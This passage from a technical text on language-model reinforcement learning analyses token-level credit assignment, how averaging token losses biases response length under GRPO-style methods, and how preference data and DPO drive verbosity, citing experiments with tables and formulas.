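| AB | 0 | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | −0.2 − 0.5 = −0.7 |
| BA or BB | 0.9 | 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 | +0.2 + 0 = +0.2 |

Rewarding expected scores favors responses that start with B, because they look promising for longer, while rewarding advantages favors AA, the best response. In text, advantages are a case of the potential-based shaping described earlier, with $\mu$'s expected score as the potential.

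### RTO: the same total, paid earlier

The practical version of RTO trains a DPO model first and then runs PPO with that model's log-ratios as token rewards:

$$r_t = \beta_1 \log\frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} - \beta_2 \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The second term is the usual KL penalty. The last token also receives the score of a small explicit reward model, which keeps responses from becoming extremely long or short.

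Zhong and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a large set of AI-labeled preferences, and varied when the policy received its reward. The table gives win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard. SimPO is similar to DPO but needs no reference model.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.5 | 14.5 |
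| PPO, score at the last token | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO, reward at every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO's rewards, collected at the end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| RTO's rewards, all at the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| DPO rewards for shaping only | 27.5 | 19.2 |

Delaying RTO's rewards to the last token leaves each response's total reward unchanged, but it lowered scores by 6 points on one benchmark and 7 on the other. The shaping run gives further evidence that timing matters. It subtracts the DPO total at the last token, so each response's total reward is only the small reward model's score, apart from the KL penalty. It still did about as well as full RTO.

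Shaping can speed up learning here only because the critic is imperfect. As with RED, the running total before a token, in this case of DPO's log-ratios, acts as a baseline. A perfect critic would adjust its predictions by exactly that total, leaving every advantage unchanged. The gain therefore suggests that the DPO model supplied information about unfinished responses that PPO's critic had not learned. This fits Nikulkov's finding that DPO's running totals can often identify the better of two half-finished responses.

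RTO matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 result with about an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO leveled off early. Zhong and colleagues take this as support for their proposition. But the token rewards in this experiment came from a model trained on whole-response preferences, so the proposition's premise did not hold. The comparison also leaves out computation. RTO has to train a DPO model and run it on every response, although its separate reward model has only 1 billion parameters, compared with 8 billion for PPO's.

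The benefit may not carry over to mathematics, where Gao and colleagues got small, mixed changes from adding DPO's token rewards to GRPO's advantages.

### Simple methods on short responses

In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues produced the best-known evidence for doing without token-level credit. They trained Pythia 6.9B on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts to summarize, and trained both Pythia and Llama-7B on dialogues. The table shows the percentage of each method's outputs that GPT-4 preferred to a reference response. RAFT samples several responses per prompt and imitates only the one with the highest reward.

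| Method | Fresh responses per prompt | TL;DR | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO | 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RAFT | 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 |
| RAFT | 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 |
| REINFORCE | 1 | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 1 | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 0 | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO uses its samples better than RAFT. With two responses per prompt, it beat RAFT with four in both Pythia experiments, because it also learns from the responses that RAFT discards. RLOO's lead over PPO is harder to interpret, since RLOO generated two or four responses per prompt. REINFORCE is a closer match for PPO, and it still beat PPO in all three comparisons. DPO, which generated no responses during training, beat REINFORCE on both dialogue tasks.

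To test whether the critic's estimates helped, Ahmadian and colleagues varied PPO's λ on the Llama dialogue task. A lower λ relies more on the critic, and training reward fell with each reduction from 1 to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. They attribute this to the low noise of a pretrained model, described earlier. In their Llama model, the most probable token held about 60 percent of the probability at each generation step after the first, and the top 16 held more than 90 percent. With so little noise for the critic to reduce, they argue, any bias it adds does more harm than good.

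That explanation is plausible for short responses, but PPO's poor scores have other causes too. On the Llama dialogue task, the version of REINFORCE with a token-level critic won 52.3 percent of comparisons, while PPO won 32.0 percent. Both methods model unfinished responses, so that can't explain the gap between them. Ahmadian and colleagues also tuned PPO slightly less, trying two learning rates for it and three for RLOO. PPO's dialogue responses were also by far the shortest, which may have made the judge less likely to prefer them.

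*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO did better than DPO. They trained Tülu 2, an open 13-billion-parameter model, with each method on the same labeled pairs from five datasets, and tested it on 11 benchmarks. PPO had the higher average score for every training dataset, and its overall lead was 0.7 points. On the HH-RLHF dialogues, which were also the source of Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue data, PPO scored 57.9 and DPO scored 57.8.

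| Skill | PPO minus DPO, average over five datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO improved coding on all five datasets. The safety gain comes almost entirely from one dataset of chatbot conversations, where DPO lowered the model's safety score much more than PPO did. The dataset mattered more than the algorithm, with DPO's average ranging from 54.7 to 61.0 across the five datasets.

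The experiment doesn't show that token-level credit caused PPO's lead. PPO and DPO used the same labels, but PPO also trained on fresh responses from the current policy, scored by a reward model. A run of RLOO with the same reward model would have separated the effect of fresh data from the effect of the critic. Ivison and colleagues suggest that some of PPO's gain in reasoning came from working through problems step by step, which the PPO-trained models did far more often.

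Better rewards helped only to a limited extent in these experiments. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the score on grade-school mathematics from 53 to 58 percent, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. When PPO also took its prompts from the mathematics training set, the mathematics score reached 62 percent, compared with 46 percent before preference training. PPO can use such prompts without new preference labels, which makes it more sample-efficient for a reason unrelated to dividing credit among tokens.

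### A critic that sees other attempts

Manvi and colleagues found a setting with longer mathematics solutions in which λ = 0 works much better than a high λ. Their method, in-context value learning, gives the critic other attempts at the same problem, each with its score. These attempts help the critic infer the right answer and show where the policy tends to go wrong. The policy never receives them as input, so it doesn't need them after training.

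The critic must not be given the outcome of the response it evaluates. Otherwise, it can predict the final score at every token, which leaves no differences between token values for assigning credit. Manvi and colleagues confirmed this with a critic that received the finished response and its reward. Its training loss fell to zero, and its token values did not correlate with those of the proper critic.

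They estimated true values by sampling eight continuations from each of nine points in 16 responses, then measured each critic's squared error:

| Critic | First third of the response | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Sees other scored attempts | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The new critic's error was less than half the ordinary critic's throughout. However, the ordinary critic was a weak baseline. In the middle third, its squared error was above 0.25, the highest that predicting 0.5 everywhere could give.

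Manvi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 fresh responses with each method. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Method | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.48 | 72.35 | 45.55 | 80.89 |
| DPO | 14.53 | 73.20 | 46.71 | 82.61 |
| GRPO | 18.96 | 79.60 | 58.05 | 84.95 |
| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0.99 | 17.29 | 78.90 | 55.08 | 83.76 |
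| PPO, ordinary critic, λ = 0 | 11.46 | 71.50 | 47.81 | 80.38 |
| PPO, new critic, λ = 0.99 | 16.56 | 79.75 | 57.42 | 83.53 |
| PPO, new critic, λ = 0 | 29.27 | 84.65 | 70.31 | 86.85 |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, but the new critic at λ = 0 led on all four benchmarks.

### Why λ = 0 failed in one study and won in the other

With ordinary critics, lowering λ to 0 reduced the reward in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiment and erased most of PPO's gains in Manvi and colleagues' mathematics experiment. The effect reversed only with the more accurate critic, as the theory of GAE predicts. Token-level credit therefore helps when the critic is accurate enough, and PPO with an ordinary critic often isn't a fair test of it.

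Response length probably matters too. A 50-token dialogue response contains few irrelevant choices to add noise, so even an accurate critic would help less than it would on a longer response.

The results at λ = 0.99 complicate this account. Manvi and colleagues say that the new critic brought little benefit there because a high λ relies on the final score, but this is true only near the end of a response. At this λ, the final score has almost no influence on tokens 1,000 positions earlier, so most advantages in a long solution still depend on how the critic's estimates change over the next hundred tokens or so. The better critic should therefore have helped at λ = 0.99 too, unless credit has to be more precise than that. Differences in the typical size of the advantages could also have changed how fast the policy learned. Runs at λ = 1 and at values between 0 and 0.99 would help distinguish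 these explanations.

### What the sample counts leave out

The figure of 1,024 responses covers only the policy's training. Before that, Manvi and colleagues generated 32 responses to every prompt in three mathematics datasets to train the critics. They also used these responses to choose PPO's 1,024 prompts, keeping only problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Those prompts alone account for 32,768 of the earlier responses. GRPO needs several responses to each prompt, so its 1,024 responses covered fewer problems than PPO's.

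The stored data don't explain the whole result. PPO at λ = 0 still failed with the ordinary critic, which trained on the same responses but didn't see other attempts alongside the one it judged. A method that imitates correct responses used all the stored data as well as the fresh samples and reached only 13.02 percent on AIME 2025. But no run trained GRPO on all those responses, the comparison a developer with a fixed budget would need.

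The critic also needs a lot of memory, because 32 attempts of 5,000 tokens each make an input of 160,000 tokens. Using fewer attempts saves memory but makes the critic somewhat less accurate. Each doubling of the number of attempts reduced its prediction loss by about 10 percent, so a group of eight would give a loss about 25 percent higher than a group of 32. GRPO already generates such groups, so a developer who uses it could give the critic other attempts without sampling more.

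The method can still need fewer generated tokens than VinePPO. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token solution, VinePPO's continuations came to 4.5 million tokens, while 31 other attempts of the same length total 310,000 and are used for every position in the response.

Manvi and colleagues trained the critic once and computed all its values before the policy changed. In a longer run, the policy would improve, and the critic and stored attempts would be based on an earlier version of it. Retraining the critic and sampling new attempts would require extra compute that the experiment doesn't include. They tested only one small model, on mathematics with right-or-wrong scores, so it is an open question whether the advantage at λ = 0 would last through a full training run.

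## How averaging the loss over tokens changes response length

A training program computes a loss term for every token in a batch and then combines these terms into one number, usually by averaging them. The choice of divisor can make responses longer or shorter over training, even when the score does not depend on length.

### Three ways to combine token losses

Write $\phi_{i,t}$ for the term that token $t$ of response $i$ contributes to GRPO's clipped objective, given earlier. On fresh samples, its gradient is the response's advantage times the gradient of the token's log-probability. Let $\Phi_i = \sum_t \phi_{i,t}$ be the total for response $i$. Three common rules for combining these totals are

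$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_i \frac{\Phi_i}{T_i}, \qquad J_{\text{DAPO}} = \frac{\sum_i \Phi_i}{\sum_i T_i}, \qquad J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \frac{\sum_i \Phi_i}{G\,L}.$$

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each response, then across responses. *DAPO* (2025) averages it over all tokens in the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sums it over all tokens and divides by a constant, such as the maximum response length $L$. This method, called Dr. GRPO for "GRPO done right," also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores.

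Suppose a group has two right and two wrong responses, so that GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1. One response of each kind has 100 tokens and the other has 400. The table gives the weight on each token under each rule, in thousandths, with $L = 500$ and the same advantages throughout.

| Response | GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +2.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Right, 400 tokens | +0.625 | +1 | +0.5 |
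| Wrong, 100 tokens | −2.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.625 | −1 | −0.5 |

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens in each answer, so when one wrong answer is four times as long as another, each of its tokens gets a quarter of the penalty. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that GRPO favors shorter correct answers and longer wrong ones.

### Which rule is biased?

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) instead blames the average over all tokens, arguing that it spreads the penalty for a long wrong answer thinly across many tokens. Verma recommends GRPO's rule as the remedy and describes the problem as the one Dr. GRPO was built to remove.

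The formulas settle this. In the unbiased gradient derived at the start, every token's weight is its response's advantage, whatever the response's length. Dr. GRPO's rule multiplies that gradient by a constant, which only changes the learning rate. GRPO's rule multiplies each response's part by $1/T_i$. Leaving aside the division by the standard deviation, its expected update for one prompt is the gradient of

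$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{r(x,y)-b}{T(y)}\right],$$

where $T(y)$ is the length of the response and the baseline $b$ stays fixed during the update. The baseline no longer cancels, because $b/T(y)$ depends on the response. A wrong answer costs $b/T$, so a longer one costs less, and a right answer earns $(1-b)/T$, so a shorter one earns more.

Suppose that after 100 tokens a solution is certain to be wrong, and the policy is equally likely to stop there or continue to 400 tokens. The advantage is −1 in both cases. Under Dr. GRPO's rule, the penalties for stopping and continuing cancel on average, so the policy's preference between them doesn't change. Under GRPO's rule, the penalty for stopping is four times as large as the penalty for continuing, so the policy learns to continue. If the solution were certain to be right, the advantage would be positive and the policy would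 learn to stop.

GRPO's rule doesn't lengthen every response. Where the chance of success equals the baseline and doesn't depend on length, the effects of right and wrong answers on length cancel. The bias acts mainly later in a response, once the policy is clearly succeeding or failing.

Averaging the loss over all tokens in a group gives long and short wrong answers the same weight per token, but a small bias remains because a response's own length is part of the divisor. In the stop-or-continue example, if the group's three other responses average 250 tokens, the remaining push toward continuing is about a sixth of GRPO's. With 15 such responses, it is about 4 percent of GRPO's. This averaging also gives less weight per token to groups with long responses, which changes the relative influence of different prompts.

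Verma's description of a thinly spread penalty thus fits GRPO's rule, which the book recommends. A long response does have more total influence under the token average, as Verma says, but it also has more in the unbiased gradient, because it contains more choices, and the updates to irrelevant choices average to zero. Verma advises switching to GRPO's rule if responses grow while accuracy stays flat. For wrong answers, the switch would add to the push toward longer responses.

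In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection to Liu, Chen and colleagues' account. They point out that when a response gets longer, the sum of its token losses grows along with the length it is divided by. That is true of the loss as a whole, but the decision to stop is a single token, so its weight shrinks as $1/T$ in a response of $T$ tokens. Their own analysis of a response's first token contains the same ratio of lengths, and they also conclude that GRPO usually favors the shorter of two right answers.

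The bias also occurs outside GRPO. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same division by response length in all five popular open-source PPO implementations they examined. They suspect developers carried the habit over from pretraining, which packs text into fixed-length blocks, so the divisor is constant.

### What happened to wrong answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. In both runs, responses grew as the reward rose. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited their growth. On five benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's. The paper shows the difference only in plots, and some of it may arise because Dr. GRPO also removes the division by the standard deviation.

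They found a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further trained on mathematical text. With GRPO, accuracy and length rose together, which a developer could easily mistake for the model learning to reason at greater length. Dr. GRPO removed much of the growth in length.

Samineni and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the Countdown puzzle, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, and measured the lengths of right and wrong answers separately. Right answers stayed roughly the same length under GRPO. Wrong answers first became shorter and then much longer, and they accounted for most of the growth in average length. When they fine-tuned the model only on its right answers, right and wrong answers stayed similar in length.

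They attribute the growth in length to giving every token the same credit and then dividing by length. Uniform credit alone can't cause it, because its average effect on irrelevant choices is zero. Dividing by length could, but they didn't test GRPO without it. Fine-tuning on both right and wrong answers also lengthened the wrong ones, although the gradient they write for that method doesn't divide by length. If their code followed that formula, something other than division by length contributed.

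One possible explanation is that, as training progresses, the model's wrong answers come increasingly from hard problems, which tend to get longer attempts. The average wrong answer could then get longer even if the model's responses to each problem did not.

Changing the rule has had less effect on accuracy. *DAPO* reports that the score on the 2024 AIME rose from 41 to 42 percent when the token average replaced GRPO's rule in a run on Qwen2.5-32B that already included several other improvements. *DAPO* keeps the change mainly for stability. Under GRPO's rule, training had produced very long responses full of gibberish and repetition, which the small penalty per token did too little to discourage.

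*Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compares training only on right answers with training only on wrong ones. GRPO's rule should push length in opposite directions in these two settings. Repeating the experiments with Dr. GRPO's correction did not change the pattern in performance, so the length bias did not explain it.

### Why GSPO can make responses shorter

GSPO also divides by length, because its importance ratio is a geometric mean over the response and the gradient of that mean contains the factor $1/T_i$. Liu, Yin and colleagues remove this factor in LUSPO (length-unbiased sequence policy optimization) by multiplying each response's loss by its length.

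They argue that the bias matters little in GRPO, where right and wrong answers contribute about equally to each update, and more in GSPO. As described earlier, GSPO's clipping can remove more wrong responses than right ones, and the pressure to shorten right answers then outweighs the pressure to lengthen wrong ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which also takes images as input, changing only the loss function, responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

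For two text models, they compared GSPO with LUSPO:

| Model | Average tokens, GSPO | Average tokens, LUSPO | AIME 2024, GSPO (percent) | AIME 2024, LUSPO (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 | 3,940 | 11.8 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 | 11,014 | 76.7 | 83.6 |

LUSPO's responses were 51 and 63 percent longer than GSPO's and its scores were higher, so GSPO's shorter responses probably made these models somewhat less accurate. The evidence that the effect is small in GRPO is weaker, because Liu, Yin and colleagues did not run GRPO without the division by length. Their argument is also about average length, which can barely change even as right answers get shorter and wrong ones get longer. A small effect on the average is therefore compatible with the long wrong answers that Liu, Chen and colleagues found.

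The training data can affect response length more than the loss function does. GSPO shortened the image model's responses when the training set contained general science and chart problems. Adding harder mathematics problems to the same set made the responses longer.

### Length and the balance between right and wrong answers

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, identify a different problem with averaging over all tokens, which they call "sign-length coupling." The balance between reinforcement and penalty depends on whether the right or wrong answers are longer. Suppose two right answers have 100 tokens each and two wrong ones have 400 each, again with advantages of +1 and −1. Under the token average, the weights on the right answers add up to +0.2 and those on the wrong answers to −0.8. Under GRPO's rule, the totals are +0.5 and −0.5.

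Their remedy, balanced aggregation, averages over the tokens of right and wrong answers separately and then weights the two averages by the number of responses:

$$J_{\text{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\left(\frac{\sum_{\text{right}} \Phi_i}{N_+}\right) + \frac{G-k}{G}\left(\frac{\sum_{\text{wrong}} \Phi_i}{N_-}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of right answers, and $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens in right and wrong answers. In the example, the totals are again +0.5 and −0.5.

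The coupling is a bias only in the sense that the positive and negative totals are unequal. They are also unequal in the unbiased gradient, which sums over all tokens too. Rebalancing the totals by scaling all positive weights by one constant and all negative weights by another doesn't change the direction of a prompt's expected update. This is because any change to the policy that raises the chance of a right answer lowers the chance of a wrong one by the same amount.

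Balanced aggregation changes the baseline. Its token weights in the example are in the ratio of +0.8 to −0.2, which are the advantages for a baseline of 0.2 instead of 0.5. This new baseline is the average score weighted by response length, since 200 of the 1,000 tokens are in right answers. The equivalence is approximate in small groups, where a response's own length noticeably affects $N_+$ or $N_-$. This baseline minimizes the noise if the noise in a response's update has a variance proportional to the response's length, so the method is better understood as reducing noise than as removing a bias.

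The experiments compared the three rules on two models and two sets of mathematics problems, with 16 responses per prompt and 500 training steps. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on six benchmarks at the last step.

| Model and training set | GRPO's rule | Token average | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.46 | 33.64 | 34.24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.81 | 43.60 | 46.95 |
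| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.72 | 32.92 | 33.19 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.14 | 43.49 | 46.40 |

Balanced aggregation had the highest final score in three of the four settings, though twice by less than half a point. At their best checkpoints, the three rules were never more than 1.4 points apart, so the method helped mainly by limiting the decline late in training. The token average declined most with Qwen3-1.7B, ending about five points below its peak on both training sets. That model also had the larger gap in length between right and wrong answers, which is consistent with both Huang and colleagues' explanation and one based on noise.

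They also report that the loss drifted far above zero under the token average but stayed close to zero under the other two rules. When wrong answers are longer, averaging over tokens is enough to push the loss above zero. The drift doesn't show that the gradient pointed the wrong way, since adding a constant to the loss leaves the gradient unchanged.

### How λ affects length in PPO

PPO has a further source of length bias in λ, the setting that controls how far later changes in the critic's prediction affect a token's advantage. Fatemi and colleagues analyze a response whose only reward comes at the last token. Let $R$ be the difference between the final score and the critic's last prediction. The advantage of a token $n$ positions before the end includes $\lambda^n R$, and these contributions add up to

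$$R\,(1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-1}) = R\,\frac{1-\lambda^T}{1-\lambda}.$$

At λ = 0.95, this sum is at most 20 times $R$ for a response of any length. Dividing by $T$ gives an average of about $R/\big(T(1-\lambda)\big)$, so a long wrong answer has a smaller average loss than a short one. Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO with λ below 1 favors longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

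Their result combines two effects because it also assumes the program divides by length. Without that division, responses of 100 and 400 tokens would have almost the same total. But λ can still affect length if the critic is wrong. Suppose a response is certain to get a score of −0.5, but the critic predicts 0 until the end. If the policy stops now, the stopping token has an advantage of −0.5. If it writes 300 more tokens first, the token at that position has an advantage of $-0.5 \times 0.95^{300}$, which is practically zero. Training then discourages stopping without discouraging continuing, so responses grow. This wouldn't happen with λ = 1, because both choices would get −0.5 and the penalties would cancel on average, or with an accurate critic, because both would get zero.

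Fatemi and colleagues tested their account by using PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response got a score of −0.5, and the loss fell as responses grew longer. The researchers take this correlation as direct evidence that minimizing the loss drives the growth, but an average loss falls automatically when $T$ rises, whatever made the responses longer. The growth itself is better evidence. When every response has the same score, an unbiased update averages to zero, so the growth points to a bias or to random drift. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of λ from that of dividing by length.

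### Telling bias from useful reasoning

Average response length can rise because a model has learned to check its work or because its failed attempts have become longer. Developers can begin to tell these causes apart by tracking the lengths of right and wrong answers separately.

Fatemi and colleagues report that on MATH-500, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 3,518 tokens in right answers and 11,519 in wrong ones, while Phi-4 averaged 529 and 1,107. Hard problems produce both long attempts and errors, so some gap would exist under any loss, and a gap isn't enough to show that the loss is biased. It is more informative to follow the same problems through training and compare the lengths of right and wrong answers to each one.

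GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which pushes correct answers to become shorter. If correct answers get longer on the same problems while accuracy rises, the division can't be the cause, and the extra reasoning is probably useful. If only wrong answers get longer and accuracy stays flat, bias from the division is the more likely explanation, and rerunning the training with a constant divisor would test it. Both comparisons assume that the reward doesn't depend on length, but scores from the reward models in the next section often do.

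A length penalty tests more directly whether a model needs its long responses, though the result can change as the model improves. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025), a model that began reinforcement learning after 5,000 steps of pretraining learned to solve its task almost entirely with long responses. Adding a length penalty from the start made training fail, because the model hadn't yet learned to solve the task in fewer tokens. When reinforcement learning began after 50,000 steps of pretraining, the model trained with the same penalty gave short, accurate responses.

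## Verbosity learned from preference data

Responses can also grow because the score itself rises with length. Reward models and DPO-trained policies learn from comparisons, and both people and AI judges tend to choose the longer of two responses. Sometimes the longer response is better because it contains more useful information. The preference becomes a bias when judges reward words that add nothing, or when training makes responses much longer than the judges preferred.

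### How strongly judges favor length

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares the choices of AI judges with those of human annotators across several languages. On average, the judges favored longer responses by 4.7 percentage points more than people did. The gap was 11.3 points for GPT-4o-mini, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favored length about 2 points less than people. When annotators called a pair a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7 percent of the time. Human annotators can also strongly favor length; in Hindi, they chose the longer response in 85.6 percent of relevance comparisons.

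*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.31 places in AI judges' rankings, and of 3 places in six-turn conversations. The analysis adjusts for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer, but not for content, so some of the rise may be because the longer answers were better.

*MeditronFO* (2026), which fine-tunes open models for medicine, found only weak correlations between length and preference (0.13 and 0.14) in two recent judges. But even a weak correlation can change which model a judge prefers overall. One judge preferred the fine-tuned EuroLLM-22B to its base model in 59.0 percent of all comparisons, but in only 45.5 percent of those where the two answers had similar lengths.

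### Length in early PPO training

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from longer responses in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B on three preference datasets: human ratings of answers (WebGPT), votes on technical answers (Stack), and dialogues in which a model deliberately wrote one better and one worse response (RLCD).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
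|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer response won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward model score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

For the last row, they sorted responses into 20-token ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each range. On WebGPT and Stack, few responses from before and after training fell in the same range, which makes those shares less certain. With a stronger KL penalty, the shares were 15, 57 and 19 percent.

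The WebGPT data slightly favored longer responses, and the reward model trained on it greatly exaggerated that preference. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models improved little on most preference pairs, and that the pairs they learned to predict confidently were mostly ones where the longer response had won. When the models were confidently wrong, they also tended to favor the longer response.

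PPO did about as well when its only reward was for approaching a target length as it did with a reward model. AI judges preferred the length-trained model to the starting model in 56 percent of comparisons on WebGPT and 64 percent on RLCD, compared with 58 and 63 percent for ordinary PPO. Length alone doesn't explain these results, because taking the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave even longer text but won only 48 and 52 percent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its responses, so it had to reach the target length with more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the length-trained model's win rates fell to 53 and 51 percent.

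### How a slight preference grows

Even a training method without defects can turn a slight preference for length into much longer responses. The optimal policy under the KL-penalized objective multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, up to a constant, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose half of the reference model's responses are long and half short, and the long ones win 55.7 percent of comparisons with short ones, as on WebGPT. If only length affects the reward, the Bradley-Terry rewards for long and short responses differ by $\log(0.557/0.443) = 0.23$.

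| $\beta$ | Long responses under the best policy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.05 | 99% |

This amplification comes from the objective, so it applies to PPO and DPO alike.

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern in Pythia 2.8B models trained with DPO. In Anthropic's dialogue data, preferred responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. The trained models wrote responses about twice as long as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ gave longer responses.

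Many of these responses were longer than almost anything in the training data, which the calculation above can't explain. Park and colleagues attribute this to how the implicit reward generalizes. The reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 percent of the reward's variance on the policy's own responses. Part of that correlation would appear even if training had not made long responses more likely. When the policy samples the text, each token's log-ratio is positive on average, because that average is a KL divergence, so the total tends to grow with length. The doubling in response length is therefore better evidence of a problem than the correlation.

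### One pair under four scores

DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer response has more terms that can add to the margin. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.50 under the reference model, and the rejected one has 100 tokens with an average of −0.60. Training then raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The table leaves out the factor $\beta$.

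| Score | Chosen, 200 tokens | Rejected, 100 tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −98 | −59 | −39 |
| Summed log-ratio (DPO) | +2 | +1 | +1 |
| Average log-probability (SimPO) | −0.49 | −0.59 | +0.10 |
| Average log-ratio | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0 |

When the chosen response has twice as many tokens as the rejected one, raising every token's log-probability by the same amount lowers DPO's loss, because DPO sums log-probabilities over each response. If the shorter response had been the chosen one, the same change would have raised the loss.

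### Does the sum discourage verbosity?

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, argues the opposite, that DPO's sum implicitly penalizes verbosity. This seems plausible because every extra token lowers a text's total log-probability (see the first row of the table). But DPO subtracts the reference model's log-probability, which is also lower for longer text. Before training, the difference is zero for responses of any length.

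The DPO gradient given earlier has no length penalty either, because the weight on each token doesn't depend on how many tokens the response has. If judges are indifferent to length, long responses beat short ones half the time, and the updates from wins and losses cancel at the start of training. If judges favor length, the updates make long responses more likely.

The same argument counts against the view that summing alone causes verbosity. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues that DPO overestimates the reward of a long chosen response, and that it underestimates the reward of a short one and learns less from it. But DPO gives a pair more weight when the chosen response's reward is too low. If the policy drifts toward long responses, DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs in which the short response was chosen,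 which counteracts the drift.

*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) suggests a more plausible asymmetry. When the rejected response is longer, DPO makes it less likely but doesn't necessarily make the shorter chosen response more likely. Experiments by Razin and colleagues showed that the lost probability can go to responses outside the pair. Some of those may also be long.

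Measured response lengths rule out a reliable length penalty, but they don't show that DPO always lengthens responses. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses. The model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,899 characters before DPO and 1,837 after. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) also reports that a method with a summed score did not make responses verbose.

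### A length term or an average

Park and colleagues subtract $\alpha T(y)$ from the reward in the KL-penalized objective, where $T(y)$ is the response's length, and repeat DPO's derivation. The loss becomes

$$L_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c) - \hat r(x,y_r) + \alpha\,(T(y_c) - T(y_r))\big)\Big].$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 1. Under the loss, this margin corresponds to a 73 percent probability of winning, so the pair's weight falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the chosen response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns less from pairs where length could explain the preference.

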